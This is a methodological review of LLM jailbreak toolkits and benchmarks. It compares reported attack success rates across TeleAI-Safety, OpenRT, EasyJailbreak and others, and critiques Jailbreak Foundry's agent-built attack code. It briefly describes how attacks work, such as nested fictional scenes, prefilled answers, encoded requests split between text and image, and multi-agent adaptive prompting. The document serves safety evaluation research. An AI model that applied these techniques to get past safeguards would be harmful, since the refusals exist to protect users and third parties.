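Shen and colleagues also estimated how many tokens a model would need to check every finished answer from the target. This is a useful baseline, because a defence that uses more tokens than a simple output check should also protect better.

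Newer models weren't reliably safer, and some Qwen3 models did worse than older Qwen2.5 models. Within a generation, larger models tended to resist attacks better. Requests about malware, fraud and privacy remained comparatively hard to defend against.

### TeleAI-Safety and the Chinese standard

TeleAI-Safety comes from the AI institute of China Telecom, a state-owned telephone and internet company. It is both a toolkit and a benchmark, with a fixed set of 342 requests. Each attack has its own script and settings file, and users can apply several defences at once. TeleAI-Safety has nearly twice as many defences as AISafetyLab, but it doesn't divide attacks into reusable Selectors and Mutators.

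Chen and colleagues based their risk categories partly on GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard for generative AI services. They also drew on China's Cybersecurity Law and its interim rules for generative AI, and compared the result with international frameworks such as the OWASP list of security risks for language models. This produced 12 categories:

- political risk
- medical risk
- personal safety
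- commercial violations
- information theft
- pornography
- insults and discrimination
- fabricated content
- violence and terrorism
- intellectual property
- harm to minors
- cybersecurity

The paper doesn't match its categories to clauses of the standard, so it's hard to separate the standard's influence from the other rules' influence. A comparison with HarmBench gives some idea of their combined effect. The HarmBench requests used to test OpenRT fall into six categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. TeleAI-Safety has separate categories for politics, commercial violations and minors, but none for chemical and biological weapons.

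The Chinese rules seem to have affected how the researchers sorted and selected requests more than what the requests ask for. Chen and colleagues collected requests from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GuidedBench, kept those that major models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refused, and removed unclear or artificial ones. They then sorted the remaining requests into the 12 categories and chose the final set. The refusal filter would have excluded a political question that Chinese rules restrict but GPT-4 answers freely. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether a model complies with the Chinese standard, even though its categories draw on that standard.

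In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested nine closed models with 15 attacks and five open models with 19. One of the attacks was Morpheus, their own agent, which revises its strategy over several rounds. The table shows results for eight of the 14 models.

| Model | Average ASR | Morpheus | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 40% | DeepInception, 27% |
| OpenAI o1 | 21% | 73% | PAIR, 52% |
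| GPT-5 | 28% | 51% | Cipher, 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 54% | Random Search, 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 57% | Past Tense and Overload, 87% |
| Grok-3 | 42% | 80% | SCAV, 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 57% | Random Search, 72% |
| Vicuna-7B | 51% | 77% | Disguise and Reconstruction Attack (DRA), 78% |

Morpheus was the best attack on seven of the nine closed models but on none of the five open ones. Random Search, which the researchers ran only on the open models, beat it on four of those five. Morpheus is a strong attack in these tests, but its lead on the closed models partly reflects which other attacks the researchers ran on them.

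Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may weaken safety, because DeepSeek-R1 had a much higher average than Llama-3.1-8B. The two models come from different developers and differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had the second-lowest average of the 14 models.

The group also tested the 29 defences on Vicuna-7B and singled out RA-LLM and ICD as particularly effective. The published attack success rates average about 13% with RA-LLM and 15% with ICD, compared with 51% for the unprotected model. But the defence tables don't show how often each defence blocks harmless requests. RA-LLM refused 93.2% of XSTest questions in the AISafetyLab experiment, so these results alone are a weak reason to use it.

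Past Tense was unusually hard to stop. It succeeded on 54% of requests without a defence, and none of the 29 defences brought it below 35%. The method adds no strange characters or elaborate story for a filter to detect, which may explain why most defences had little effect.

### OpenRT: images, conversations and agents

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also helped create EasyJailbreak, released OpenRT in January 2026. It has six components: Model, Dataset, Attack, Judge, Evaluator and Orchestrator. The names can be confusing because EasyJailbreak calls its judge the Evaluator. In OpenRT, the Judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, the Evaluator calculates overall results, and the Orchestrator runs the experiment.

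OpenRT's 37 attacks include two white-box methods, one for text and one for images. The black-box attacks include nine that use images, others that develop over a conversation, and several in which multiple agents cooperate. The software can keep a conversation history and pass images to a model.

Developers can add an attack to OpenRT without editing the rest of the software. They write the attack with a standard interface and register it under a name in the component registry. Users can then put that name in a settings file, and OpenRT finds the code and connects it to the chosen model, requests and judge.

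OpenRT also runs many requests at once, which saves time because most of a run is spent waiting for other companies' servers to answer. The Shanghai group, which publishes its code as AI45Lab, advertises a 30-fold increase in throughput over running requests one at a time. The paper's experiments used 25 parallel workers per model, which alone would give at most a 25-fold gain, so the larger figure presumably comes from a different setup. Running requests in parallel doesn't remove the delays within an attack like PAIR, where each prompt depends on the previous answer.

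If an attack crashes on a request, the Orchestrator logs the error, records an unsuccessful attack and continues. This prevents one fault from ending a long run, but a connection error can lower the success rate as if the model had resisted.

### OpenRT's test of 20 models

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on HarmBench's standard requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the attacker model wherever an attack needed one. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and only 5 out of 5 counted as a success. The attack success rate averaged 49.14% and ranged from 13.44% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was 22.94% for GPT-5.2 and 33.34% for Gemini 3 Pro.

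The averages for Claude, GPT and Gemini cover 35 attacks, while those for DeepSeek and nine other models cover only the 26 of these that use text. On those 26, Claude Haiku 4.5's average would be 11.4%, so the gap between it and DeepSeek-V3.2 would be slightly larger.

The image attacks revealed a weakness in Claude Haiku 4.5 that text attacks would have missed. MML, which splits an encoded request between text and an image, succeeded on 75% of requests to that model, more than any other attack did. It succeeded on only 4.5% of requests to GPT-5.2.

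Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed templates are becoming less effective, while adaptive attacks, which adjust based on a model's answers, remain strong. The results for eight attacks show this pattern, with some exceptions. The averages in this table are calculated from the published rates for each model.

| Attack | Method | Average over 20 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
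| EvoSynth | Agents write and revise attack code | 98.7% | 74% | 100% |
| X-Teaming | Agents plan and adapt a conversation | 89.3% | 47.5% | 99% |
| Mousetrap | Nested logic hides the request | 79.2% | 0% | 100% |
| PAIR | Attacker model revises the prompt | 75.5% | 13% | 98.5% |
| DeepInception | Nested fictional scenes | 50.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Jailbroken | Combination of templates | 41.8% | 0% | 99% |
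| Prefill | Supplies the start of an answer | 32.3% | 0% | 99.5% |
| RedQueen | Conversation conceals the intent | 9.3% | 0% | 47% |

DeepInception, Jailbroken and Prefill still worked on nearly every request to some models but failed completely on others. EvoSynth and X-Teaming were much more consistent. RedQueen uses a conversation but did worse than the simple templates, so a conversation alone didn't make an attack strong. Mousetrap did well without multiple agents or a conversation.

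The adaptive attacks also had more chances to succeed. Against GPT-5.2, Jailbroken and Prefill each used fewer than 200,000 tokens in total, while X-Teaming used somewhere between 1.6 and 3.3 million. Those extra attempts could explain part of X-Teaming's advantage. But GPTFuzzer succeeded on only 11% of requests, even though it used 9.44 million tokens and 9,705 model calls, the most of any attack.

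OpenRT's results also call for caution because, in its published example, the same judge guides the attack and scores the result. If the main experiment used the same setup, some of the prompts counted as successes could have exploited mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, without breaking the target model. EvoSynth's perfect score on 18 of the 20 models would be more convincing with human labels for a sample of the models' answers.

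Wang and colleagues also argue that closed models are about as vulnerable as open ones, but their results only partly support this. Some closed models did badly, including Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 65%, but the five models with the lowest averages were all closed.

A few of OpenRT's results may be due to faults in its versions of the attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 83.5% of requests to Mistral Large 3 but on no more than 21.5% for any other model. On Llama-4 Scout it scored 0%, while the older AutoDAN scored 64.5%. It should be possible to tell from the logs whether errors caused some of these failures. Any fault in AutoDAN-Turbo could also affect the results of *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on training a safer model, which used OpenRT's version as one of five attacks to test its defence.

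*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used 27 of OpenRT's attacks but excluded Rainbow Teaming because OpenRT's version ignores the request it is supposed to test. Wang and colleagues' own figures also point to this problem, since they show that Rainbow Teaming produced virtually identical prompts for different requests. Its published success rates, which range from 0.5% to 96.5%, are therefore not a reliable measure of whether models comply with the HarmBench requests.

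OpenRT's collection seems to have grown since the paper. SourcePulse's *OpenRT by AI45Lab*, a third-party description of the software, gives a total of more than 42 attacks. The installable package has changed less often, and in May 2026 the newest version on PyPI (2026), the main public index of Python software, was still 0.0.2, released on 10 January. The 20-model experiment is becoming dated because developers have replaced many of the models in it.

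### How the toolkits rank themselves

PandaGuard, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT each include a table that compares their toolkit with earlier ones. AISafetyLab has no such table, although it claims to be the first to integrate a variety of defences. The three tables use different columns, and each paper's choice of columns favours its own toolkit.

Shen and colleagues counted attacks, defences, judges, models and ways of connecting to models. PandaGuard leads in three of the five categories, but their table shows that AISafetyLab has more defences and JailJudge, a benchmark for judges, has more judging methods. This is the most informative of the three tables because readers can check the numbers.

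The number of attacks in a toolkit depends on what counts as one attack. PandaGuard's 19 attacks include five role-play templates from the same website and separate entries for rewriting a request in the past and future tenses. Wang and colleagues treat variants of a method as one attack, so PandaGuard's total would probably be lower under their rule.

Chen and colleagues' table uses ticks and crosses to show whether each toolkit includes attacks, defences, judges, a standard dataset and methods developed by its own team. TeleAI-Safety and JailJudge have a tick in every column. PandaGuard has a cross for judges, although its paper compares a refusal rule with three prompted models as judges. It also has a cross for self-developed methods, although the PandaGuard team developed Overload, one of the attacks in TeleAI-Safety.

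The OpenRT table compares toolkits on number of attacks, support for images and conversations, parallel running and ease of use. It has no column for defences, which OpenRT lacks, and it omits AISafetyLab and PandaGuard. It rates TeleAI-Safety's configurability as only "medium", even though Wang and colleagues define "high" as using YAML settings files and TeleAI-Safety uses them.

All four toolkits also include methods by members of their own teams:

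| Toolkit | Methods from its own researchers |
|---|---|
| AISafetyLab | Safe Unlearning and Goal Prioritization (defences) |
| PandaGuard | Overload (attack), Jailbreak Antidote (defence) |
| TeleAI-Safety | Morpheus (attack), RADAR (judge) |
| OpenRT | EvoSynth, Mousetrap and IDEATOR (attacks) |

Researchers who test their own methods know the best settings for them and may spend less time tuning a competitor's. This concern is greatest for OpenRT, where EvoSynth had the highest or joint-highest success rate on 19 of 20 models and IDEATOR had the highest average among the image attacks. However, it makes sense for researchers to include code they already have, and their methods may just be good.

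The AISafetyLab paper undersells Goal Prioritization, one of its own team's methods. It names Prompt Guard, RA-LLM and Self Evaluation as the most effective defences for a model in use, although attacks succeeded less often against Goal Prioritization than against the last two, and it refused fewer harmless questions. In a later independent test by Chen and colleagues, Goal Prioritization reduced the average attack success rate on Vicuna-7B from 51% to about 24%. This was a useful improvement, but much smaller than the fall from 61.2% to 10.2% that its creators had measured.

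## Jailbreak Foundry: turning papers into attack code automatically

In EasyJailbreak and the toolkits that followed it, people had to write or adapt the code for every attack. This became a bottleneck as researchers kept publishing new attacks. Fang and colleagues cite a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024.

Jailbreak Foundry, a system by Fang and colleagues at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Melbourne, uses AI agents to write attack code. It has three parts: a shared library, a team of agents that turn papers into attack modules, and a common test for the finished modules. The group released the first version of its paper in February 2026 and a revision in July, when they also presented the work at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

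### From a paper to a working module

The library contains the code that most attacks need, such as model connections, retries, logs and cost records, so a module needs only the attack method and its settings. The module takes a harmful request and returns a prompt, and the library handles the rest of the run.

Three agents produce each module, and each uses a different company's model.

1. The planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper, including its appendices, and any code that the paper links to. It then writes a detailed specification of the attack's steps, settings and stopping rules.
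2. The coder (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) writes the module from this specification and runs it on at least one request to catch crashes.
3. The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the code with the specification without running it, and sends a list of any faults back to the coder.

The coder and auditor repeat their steps until the auditor finds no faults or they reach a fixed number of rounds. The system then runs the module under conditions as close as possible to the original paper's and compares the success rate with the published one.

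The auditor accepts a module only at "100% fidelity", but this mostly means fidelity to the specification. It is instructed not to read the paper, although it can consult the original code if there is any. If the planner misreads a paper that has no code, the auditor is unlikely to catch the mistake.

In the group's own tests, replacing Gemini with Kimi-K2.5 as the planner cut the success rate of an attack called GTA from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. A bad plan was much worse than no plan, and the auditor didn't prevent the drop even though GTA's original code was available. But these were single runs on one attack, and a simpler attack did slightly better with Kimi as planner.

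The agents took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack, ranging from 3 to 96. This time includes writing, auditing and brief testing, but not the full comparison with the published result. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack. About 3.24 million of these were cached because the model had already processed the same text, and cached tokens usually cost less.

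### How close the reproductions came

The group reproduced 30 attacks, counting variants of the same method separately. For each attack $i$, let $p_i$ be the published success rate and $r_i$ the reproduced one. There are two simple ways to average the gaps:

$$\text{mean gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-p_i),\qquad \text{mean absolute gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|r_i-p_i|$$

Fang and colleagues emphasise the mean gap of +0.26 percentage points, an average in which positive and negative gaps cancel out. If one reproduction is 20 points too high and another is 20 points too low, the mean gap is zero even though both are poor copies. The other measures in this table, calculated from the published results, give a better idea of the typical error.

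| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean gap | +0.26 points |
| Mean absolute gap | 5.7 points |
| Median absolute gap | 4.2 points |
| Largest shortfall | −16 points (ISA) |
| Largest excess | +20 points (SATA-MLM) |
| Reproductions within 5 points | 18 of 30 |
| Reproductions more than 10 points off | 6 of 30 |

For three attacks, the published gap doesn't match the two success rates next to it. Recalculating those gaps raises the mean absolute gap only slightly, to 5.9 points.

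The mean is even more misleading in *Paper2Skill*. Its six reproduced attacks had a mean gap of −0.22 points, but the individual gaps ranged from −34 to +37.5 and averaged 16.7 in absolute value.

Jailbreak Foundry's typical error is much smaller than that, and some of it is probably chance. Seventeen of the 30 reproduced rates are exact multiples of 2%, which suggests that many tests used 50 requests. With 50 requests and a true success rate of 85%, random variation alone would produce an average absolute gap of about four points. The six gaps above ten points are harder to attribute to chance.

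A small gap doesn't prove that the code is faithful, either. Half of the attacks had published success rates above 90%, mostly on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Those models were so vulnerable that a rather different version of an attack might also have scored above 90%. The group also used GPT-4o to judge the results of three attacks that people had originally judged, which could have changed the results.

The researchers therefore checked some of the code and its behaviour directly. They compared their version of Past Tense with the original on three requests. Both succeeded and failed on the same ones, although the new version needed two extra rewrites for one success. They also compared four modules with the original code on eight criteria, including prompts, settings and stopping rules. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16. One of them, ReNeLLM, had a success rate 13.5 points above the published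 figure, so even fairly faithful code can give a noticeably different result. These checks are encouraging, but they cover only a few of the 30 attacks.

### Extra refinement for low scores

If a reproduced attack's success rate is more than 10 points below the published rate, an agent looks for differences that might explain the shortfall and then revises the module. Attacks that score more than 10 points above the published rate don't get this revision, so the rule can raise the mean gap even if it makes individual reproductions more accurate.

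The effect seems to be modest. The group reports that refinement improved the mean gap of six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without that improvement, the mean for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 instead of +0.26. (In the final results, the six attacks marked as refined have a mean gap of −5.7, so the effect could be slightly larger.)

The excesses that the rule ignores matter about as much. SATA-MLM, SATA-ELP, JailExpert and ReNeLLM all scored more than 10 points above their published rates. If refinement had brought these four down to the published figures, the overall mean would have been about −1.9. Some of the excess may come from improvements to the original method. The researchers mention retries and more consistent handling of hidden keywords, which reduced invalid answers. Such changes make the copy less faithful, even if they strengthen the attack.

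*CIPHER* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for attacks on image generators, with a fairer rule. The rule is to investigate large gaps from the published results in either direction and to allow only engineering repairs, such as fixing timeouts, not changes to the attack or its settings. Across 11 attacks, the paper reports a mean absolute gap of 3.3 points and a median of 1.7. Both systems still revise code after comparing its results with the published ones, so the final agreement is weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt.

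### With and without the original code

The group also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original researchers' code as a reference. The published success rates for these attacks averaged 77.0%. The rebuilt versions averaged 66.5% without the code, about 10 points too low, and 86.3% with it, about 9 points too high. The average was therefore nearly as far from the published figure with the code as without it, although Fang and colleagues present the increase as an improvement in fidelity in their package description.

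The individual results make the problem clearer. The paper-only figures here come from subtracting each attack's reported gain from its result with code.

| Attack | Published ASR | Paper only | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

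For four of the five attacks, the version built without the code was closer to the published rate than the version built with it. The exception was GTA, for which the version built with the code was much closer. GTA is a complicated attack with several turns of conversation, and its paper evidently left out important details.

The researchers chose some of these attacks because their versions with code had far exceeded the published rates, so the sample is biased against code and can't show that original code generally makes reproductions worse. In the CIPHER experiments, the mean absolute gap was 1.4 points for seven attacks with public code and 6.6 for four without it. The Jailbreak Foundry comparison mainly shows that code can supply missing details and that a higher success rate is a poor measure of fidelity.

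### How much code the library saves

For the 22 attacks with usable original code, the agents cut 22,714 lines to 9,549, a 58% reduction. The package description gives the reduction as 42%, but that is the share of lines that remains. The new total excludes the 2,014-line shared library. Counting the library once lowers the reduction to 49%.

Most of the reduction comes from removing repeated code for tasks such as loading requests and recording results. DeepInception went from 536 lines to 101, but the part that carries out the attack stayed at 18 lines. A few modules grew, including Mousetrap, because its original code was in a notebook, a format for running code in separate blocks, and the agents had to turn it into an ordinary program.

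Fang and colleagues also state that 82.5% of the integrated code is shared. That figure is an average across attacks, and it counts the whole library again for each one. It is a reasonable estimate of how much of the code behind a single attack already exists when someone adds it. If each line is counted only once, the library makes up about 14% of the combined code for the library and the attack modules.

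### The common test

For the common test, the group ran all 30 attacks on ten models, taking requests from AdvBench and using GPT-4o as the judge. Results varied greatly between attacks, even on the same model.

| Model | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, including DeepInception and TAP. But two versions of JAIL-CON, which mixes the harmful request with another task, succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests. Someone who tested either model with only a few attacks could easily have concluded that it was safe.

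Fang and colleagues also conclude that the best way to search for a prompt depends on the target model. On GPT-4, victim-in-the-loop attacks, which adapt to the target's answers, averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for sampling attacks. On GPT-5.1, sampling attacks did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8% for victim-in-the-loop attacks.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it appears, because there are only five sampling attacks and two are versions of JAIL-CON. The other three averaged about 24% on GPT-5.1, slightly less than the adaptive attacks. JAIL-CON's disguise may therefore explain the result better than sampling does.

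The common test uses the same requests, models and judge for every attack, but each attack keeps the budget from its original paper. PAIR and GTA, for instance, used far more tokens per request than ReNeLLM or EquaCode. Keeping the original budgets is sensible for testing published methods as their creators intended, but it doesn't show which method would work best with the same resources.

The treatment of errors could also affect the comparison. The coder is instructed to exclude a request from the success rate if a model call fails after several retries. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 50 requests, fails on five and crashes on five. Its success rate would be 89% under this rule, but 80% if crashes counted as failures, as they do in OpenRT and in CIPHER's common test.

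### Limits and later use

The experiments cover only text attacks that need little or no access to a model's internals. White-box attacks such as GCG need gradients, which the current attack interface doesn't provide, and image attacks would need different inputs and judges. The library has an interface for defences, but the group left systematic testing of them to future work. An attack that doesn't fit the library's existing structure still requires a programmer.

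The selected papers all had results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, so it is unclear how well the agents would handle papers with unusual tests or incomplete descriptions. The common test also relies on a single judge.

The software can also search for new papers, select suitable attacks, build them and test them automatically. This addresses the original bottleneck most directly, though the group acknowledges that easier reproduction could also help people misuse attacks. Users also face a security risk, because a paper or its code could contain hidden instructions for the agents. The researchers recommend treating papers and code as untrusted and list stronger safeguards as future work.

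Fang and colleagues have opened a public leaderboard where other researchers can submit attacks for the common test. However, the two closest later projects don't independently check the existing modules. Sheng and colleagues cite Jailbreak Foundry as a predecessor but don't report running it. One of their joint first authors is also affiliated with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

*Paper2Skill*, from a separate group, calls Jailbreak Foundry the closest work to its own but compares the two only on published token counts. *Paper2Skill* used about 33,000 tokens to convert each paper, less than 1% of Jailbreak Foundry's average. But it produces reusable instructions for a language model instead of attack code, and then needs about 70,000 tokens to prepare each test case. After roughly 55 cases, it would have used more tokens than Jailbreak Foundry used to build a module, although Jailbreak Foundry's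 attacks also use tokens when they run.

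## Whether different toolkits report the same success rates

Jailbreak Foundry's reproductions copied each original paper's test conditions as closely as possible, and their success rates differed from the published ones by about six percentage points on average. Most toolkits use their own conditions, and results from two of them can differ by more than 80 points for the same attack on the same model.

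### EasyJailbreak's results from 2024

Zhou and colleagues ran 11 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and the settings from each attack's original paper. GPT-4-turbo judged the final answers. The table shows each model's average over all 11 attacks and its results for four of them.

| Model | Average ASR | JailBroken | AutoDAN | Cipher | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31% | 6% | 51% | 61% | 27% |
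| GPT-4 | 33% | 58% | 2% | 75% | 20% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 37% | 4% | 72% | 90% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57% | 100% | 45% | 80% | 19% |
| InternLM-7B | 71% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 86% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 74% | 100% | 99% | 58% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| ChatGLM3 | 77% | 95% | 89% | 78% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B | 83% | 100% | 97% | 76% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 100% | 98% | 97% | 95% |

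These models are all obsolete, but their results show that models with similar average attack success rates can be vulnerable to different attacks. GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B-Chat look about equally safe on average, but JailBroken worked far better on GPT-4 and AutoDAN worked far better on Llama. A different selection of attacks could have made either model look much safer than the other.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that closed models were safer, with an average attack success rate of 45% compared with 66% for open ones. However, they tested only two closed models, and both Llama 2 models did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. They also found that the 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna did slightly worse than the 7B versions. Much of that difference comes from the Cipher attack. Without it, the gap between the two Vicuna models shrinks from about six points to two.

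The EasyJailbreak paper gives the average success rate as 60% in some places and 63% in others. The individual results average 62.8%, so 63% is correct. Without CodeChameleon they average 61%, so the lower figure may come from an earlier draft that didn't include that attack.

More seriously, the results table on the EasyJailbreak website is missing one value in each of the rows for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B-Chat. In the two GPT rows, the figures after ICA seem to be one column too far to the left. The table lists PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 as 100%, while the paper gives 19%. Moving the figures one column to the right puts 19% under PAIR.

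Some results differ even where the columns match. GPTFuzzer's success rate on GPT-3.5 is 86% on the website and 35% in the paper, and Cipher's on Vicuna-7B is 57% and 28%. The same project published both sets of figures without explaining the differences.

### Three tests of Vicuna-7B

Vicuna-7B is the best model for comparing toolkits because EasyJailbreak, AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety all tested it without a defence. The three tests share ten attacks.

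| Attack | EasyJailbreak | AISafetyLab | TeleAI-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 100% | 46% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92% | 50% |
| PAIR | 99% | 64% | 74% |
| GCG | 94% | 82% | 58% |
| MultiLingual | 94% | 36% | 25% |
| GPTFuzzer | 93% | 88% | 72% |
| ReNeLLM | 77% | 72% | 47% |
| ICA | 51% | 24% | 11% |
| DeepInception | 29% | 70% | 68% |
| Cipher | 28% | 34% | 17% |
| Average | 77% | 61% | 43% |

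EasyJailbreak and AISafetyLab report success rates within eight percentage points of each other for GPTFuzzer, ReNeLLM, AutoDAN and Cipher. AISafetyLab used only 50 requests, so chance could explain gaps of that size, but not the 54-point gap for JailBroken or the 58-point gap for MultiLingual.

EasyJailbreak's scores are usually the highest, but DeepInception did much worse in EasyJailbreak than in the other two tests. A stricter judge or harder requests in those two tests therefore can't fully explain the differences.

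There are six likely causes. Published experiments isolate only three of them.

| Possible cause | Experiment that isolates it | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | TeleAI-Safety scored the same answers with 19 judges | PAIR: 2% to 98% |
| Query budget | AutoDAN-Turbo's creators varied the number of queries | From 6–20% to 35–66%, depending on the model |
| Implementation | Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt attacks with different coding agents | ReNeLLM: 54% to 72% |
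| Harmful requests | None in these papers | Unknown |
| Attacker model | None in these papers | Unknown |
| Version of the target model | None in these papers | Unknown |

### Matching the judges

Chen and colleagues published the score from each of TeleAI-Safety's 19 judges as well as the averages used above, so the toolkits' judges can be matched approximately. EasyJailbreak used GPT-4-turbo, whose closest counterpart is TeleAI-Safety's GPT-4 judge. AISafetyLab used Llama Guard 3, which is one of the 19.

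| Attack | EasyJailbreak (GPT-4-turbo) | TeleAI-Safety (GPT-4) | AISafetyLab (Llama Guard 3) | TeleAI-Safety (Llama Guard 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94% | 88% | 82% | 91% |
| GPTFuzzer | 93% | 92% | 88% | 82% |
| PAIR | 99% | 96% | 64% | 94% |
| MultiLingual | 94% | 28% | 36% | 20% |
| JailBroken | 100% | 13% | 46% | 14% |
| DeepInception | 29% | 81% | 70% | 84% |

With similar judges, EasyJailbreak and TeleAI-Safety report nearly the same success rates for GCG, GPTFuzzer and PAIR, so the difference in judges probably explains most of the original gap on those three attacks. Across all ten attacks, however, the average gap only falls from 41 to 34 points.

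Matching the judge barely changes AISafetyLab's average gap from TeleAI-Safety, which stays at about 19 points. The gap for PAIR grows from 10 points to 30, because the original scores were similar only where several differences cancelled out.

The choice of judge almost certainly doesn't explain the difference in JailBroken's reported success rates, since none of TeleAI-Safety's 19 judges put its success rate above 19%. For DeepInception, the judge's instructions may matter. Zhou and colleagues used grading instructions from GPTFuzzer, and two GPT-4 judges with different instructions could easily disagree about an answer that is mostly fiction. When Zhang and colleagues tested DeepInception against defences, they found that AISafetyLab's judge counted many such answers as successes.

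The choice of judge also doesn't explain the gap between toolkits on TAP, which EasyJailbreak didn't test. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, TAP succeeded on 76% of requests in AISafetyLab and 26% in TeleAI-Safety. TAP extends PAIR, which reached 94% in the same TeleAI-Safety test, so TAP's much lower rate there is surprising. It could reflect a small query budget, an overactive filter or a fault in the code.

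### Counting several attempts as one

An attack can also appear stronger because it gets more attempts. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on request $i$. If the attempts are independent and an attack makes $K$ of them for each of $n$ requests, the expected success rates are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_1=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

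The first formula counts single attempts. The second counts a request as broken if at least one attempt works.

The single-attempt success rate isn't enough to predict the result of repeated attempts. Suppose the rate is 10%. If one request in ten always works and the others never do, 25 attempts per request still give 10%. If every request works 10% of the time, 25 attempts give 93%.

Microsoft researchers examined this effect in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, using 100 harmful prompts from the MaliciousInstruct collection. They varied the target's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The average single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. Two tests at different temperatures could therefore produce similar success rates for single attempts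 but different rates after many attempts.

The researchers also compared two ways of scoring repeated attempts. In one, a separate scoring model picks the most promising answer and the judge assesses only that answer. In the other, the judge assesses every answer, and one positive verdict is enough to count as a success. The second method can never give a lower success rate than the first on the same answers.

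Different counting rules could explain much of the disagreement about JailBroken. EasyJailbreak's recipe contains 12 ways of disguising a request. If each worked 12% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work on 78% of requests. At 46% each, at least one would work on over 99%. EasyJailbreak's 100% could therefore mean that at least one disguise worked on each request, while TeleAI-Safety's 12% could be the success rate of a typical disguise. Counting rules could also affect the MultiLingual results if one toolkit tries several languages and another tries only one.

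This is only a hypothesis, because the papers don't explain how the variants were combined. Other researchers could test it by scoring each disguise separately in EasyJailbreak's published outputs.

Extra queries give attacks that learn from failure more to learn from, as well as more chances to succeed. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) introduced an attack that develops its own strategies and reuses them. With 10 queries per request, the attack succeeded on 6.2% to 19.6% of requests, depending on the target model. The range rose to 20.0% to 50.3% with 25 queries, and to 34.6% to 66.3% with 125. PAIR and TAP improved only modestly with more queries. A larger query budget can therefore change which attack looks best as well as raise success rates.

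### Requests, attacker models and target versions

The three Vicuna tests used requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and TeleAI-Safety's own set. Chen and colleagues removed requests that major models would answer, which may have made their set harder and lowered its scores. But none of the three groups ran the same attack on two request sets with everything else unchanged, so the size of this effect is unknown.

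PAIR, TAP and ReNeLLM also depend on the quality of the attacker model, and Zhou and colleagues don't name the one they used in their main test. But different attacker models can't explain the disagreement about DeepInception and ICA, because those attacks use prompts written in advance.

Differences in the target model are easier to avoid with open models because researchers can download identical weights. EasyJailbreak and AISafetyLab both used version 1.5 of Vicuna-7B, so the model version can't explain their different success rates for JailBroken. Even with the same weights, a different system prompt or answer length can change the result. With commercial models, the developer may also change the model or its filters between two tests.

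### GPT-4 in EasyJailbreak and Jailbreak Foundry

EasyJailbreak and Jailbreak Foundry both tested three attacks on GPT-4, using AdvBench requests and a GPT-4 model as judge, so their setups were more similar than those of the Vicuna tests.

| Attack | Original paper | EasyJailbreak | Jailbreak Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 62% | 20% | 64% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 38% | 72.4% |
| DeepInception | 41.6% | 35% | 42% |

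The two toolkits' success rates differ by only seven points on DeepInception, a fixed template with few settings to get wrong. The gaps are much larger for PAIR and ReNeLLM, which involve a search and an extra model. This fits the idea that attacks with more components are harder to reproduce, although three attacks are too few to show a pattern.

EasyJailbreak's version of PAIR succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna-7B, so it wasn't completely broken. Its low score on GPT-4 could be due to a smaller query budget, a weaker attacker model or a different version of GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues used the June 2023 version, while Fang and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

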